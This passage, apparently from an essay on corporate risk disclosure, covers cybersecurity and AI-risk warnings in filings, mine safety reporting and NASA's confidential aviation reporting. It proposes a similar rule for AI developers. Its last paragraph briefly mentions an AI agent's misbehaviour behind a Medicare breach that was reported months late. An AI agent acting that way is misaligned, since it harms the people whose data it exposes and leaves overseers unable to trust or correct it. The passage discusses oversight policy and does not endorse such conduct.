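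Companies can also hide information by disclosing too much. Allmendinger and colleagues report that companies that warned of cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After American regulators issued guidance on these risks in 2011, companies started including the warnings regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened. The same may be happening with AI. The share of companies mentioning AI risks in their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many of the warnings were generic.

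Some evidence suggests that candour has benefits. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed such risks. They also cite one in which injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. All mine operators had to report, so none could avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet.

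Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the regulator usually won't fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule could reduce the penalty for AI developers that promptly report an agent's misbehaviour and keep the full penalty for those that hide it. If OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach in June, such a rule would have given it a reason to tell Australia then rather than in September.
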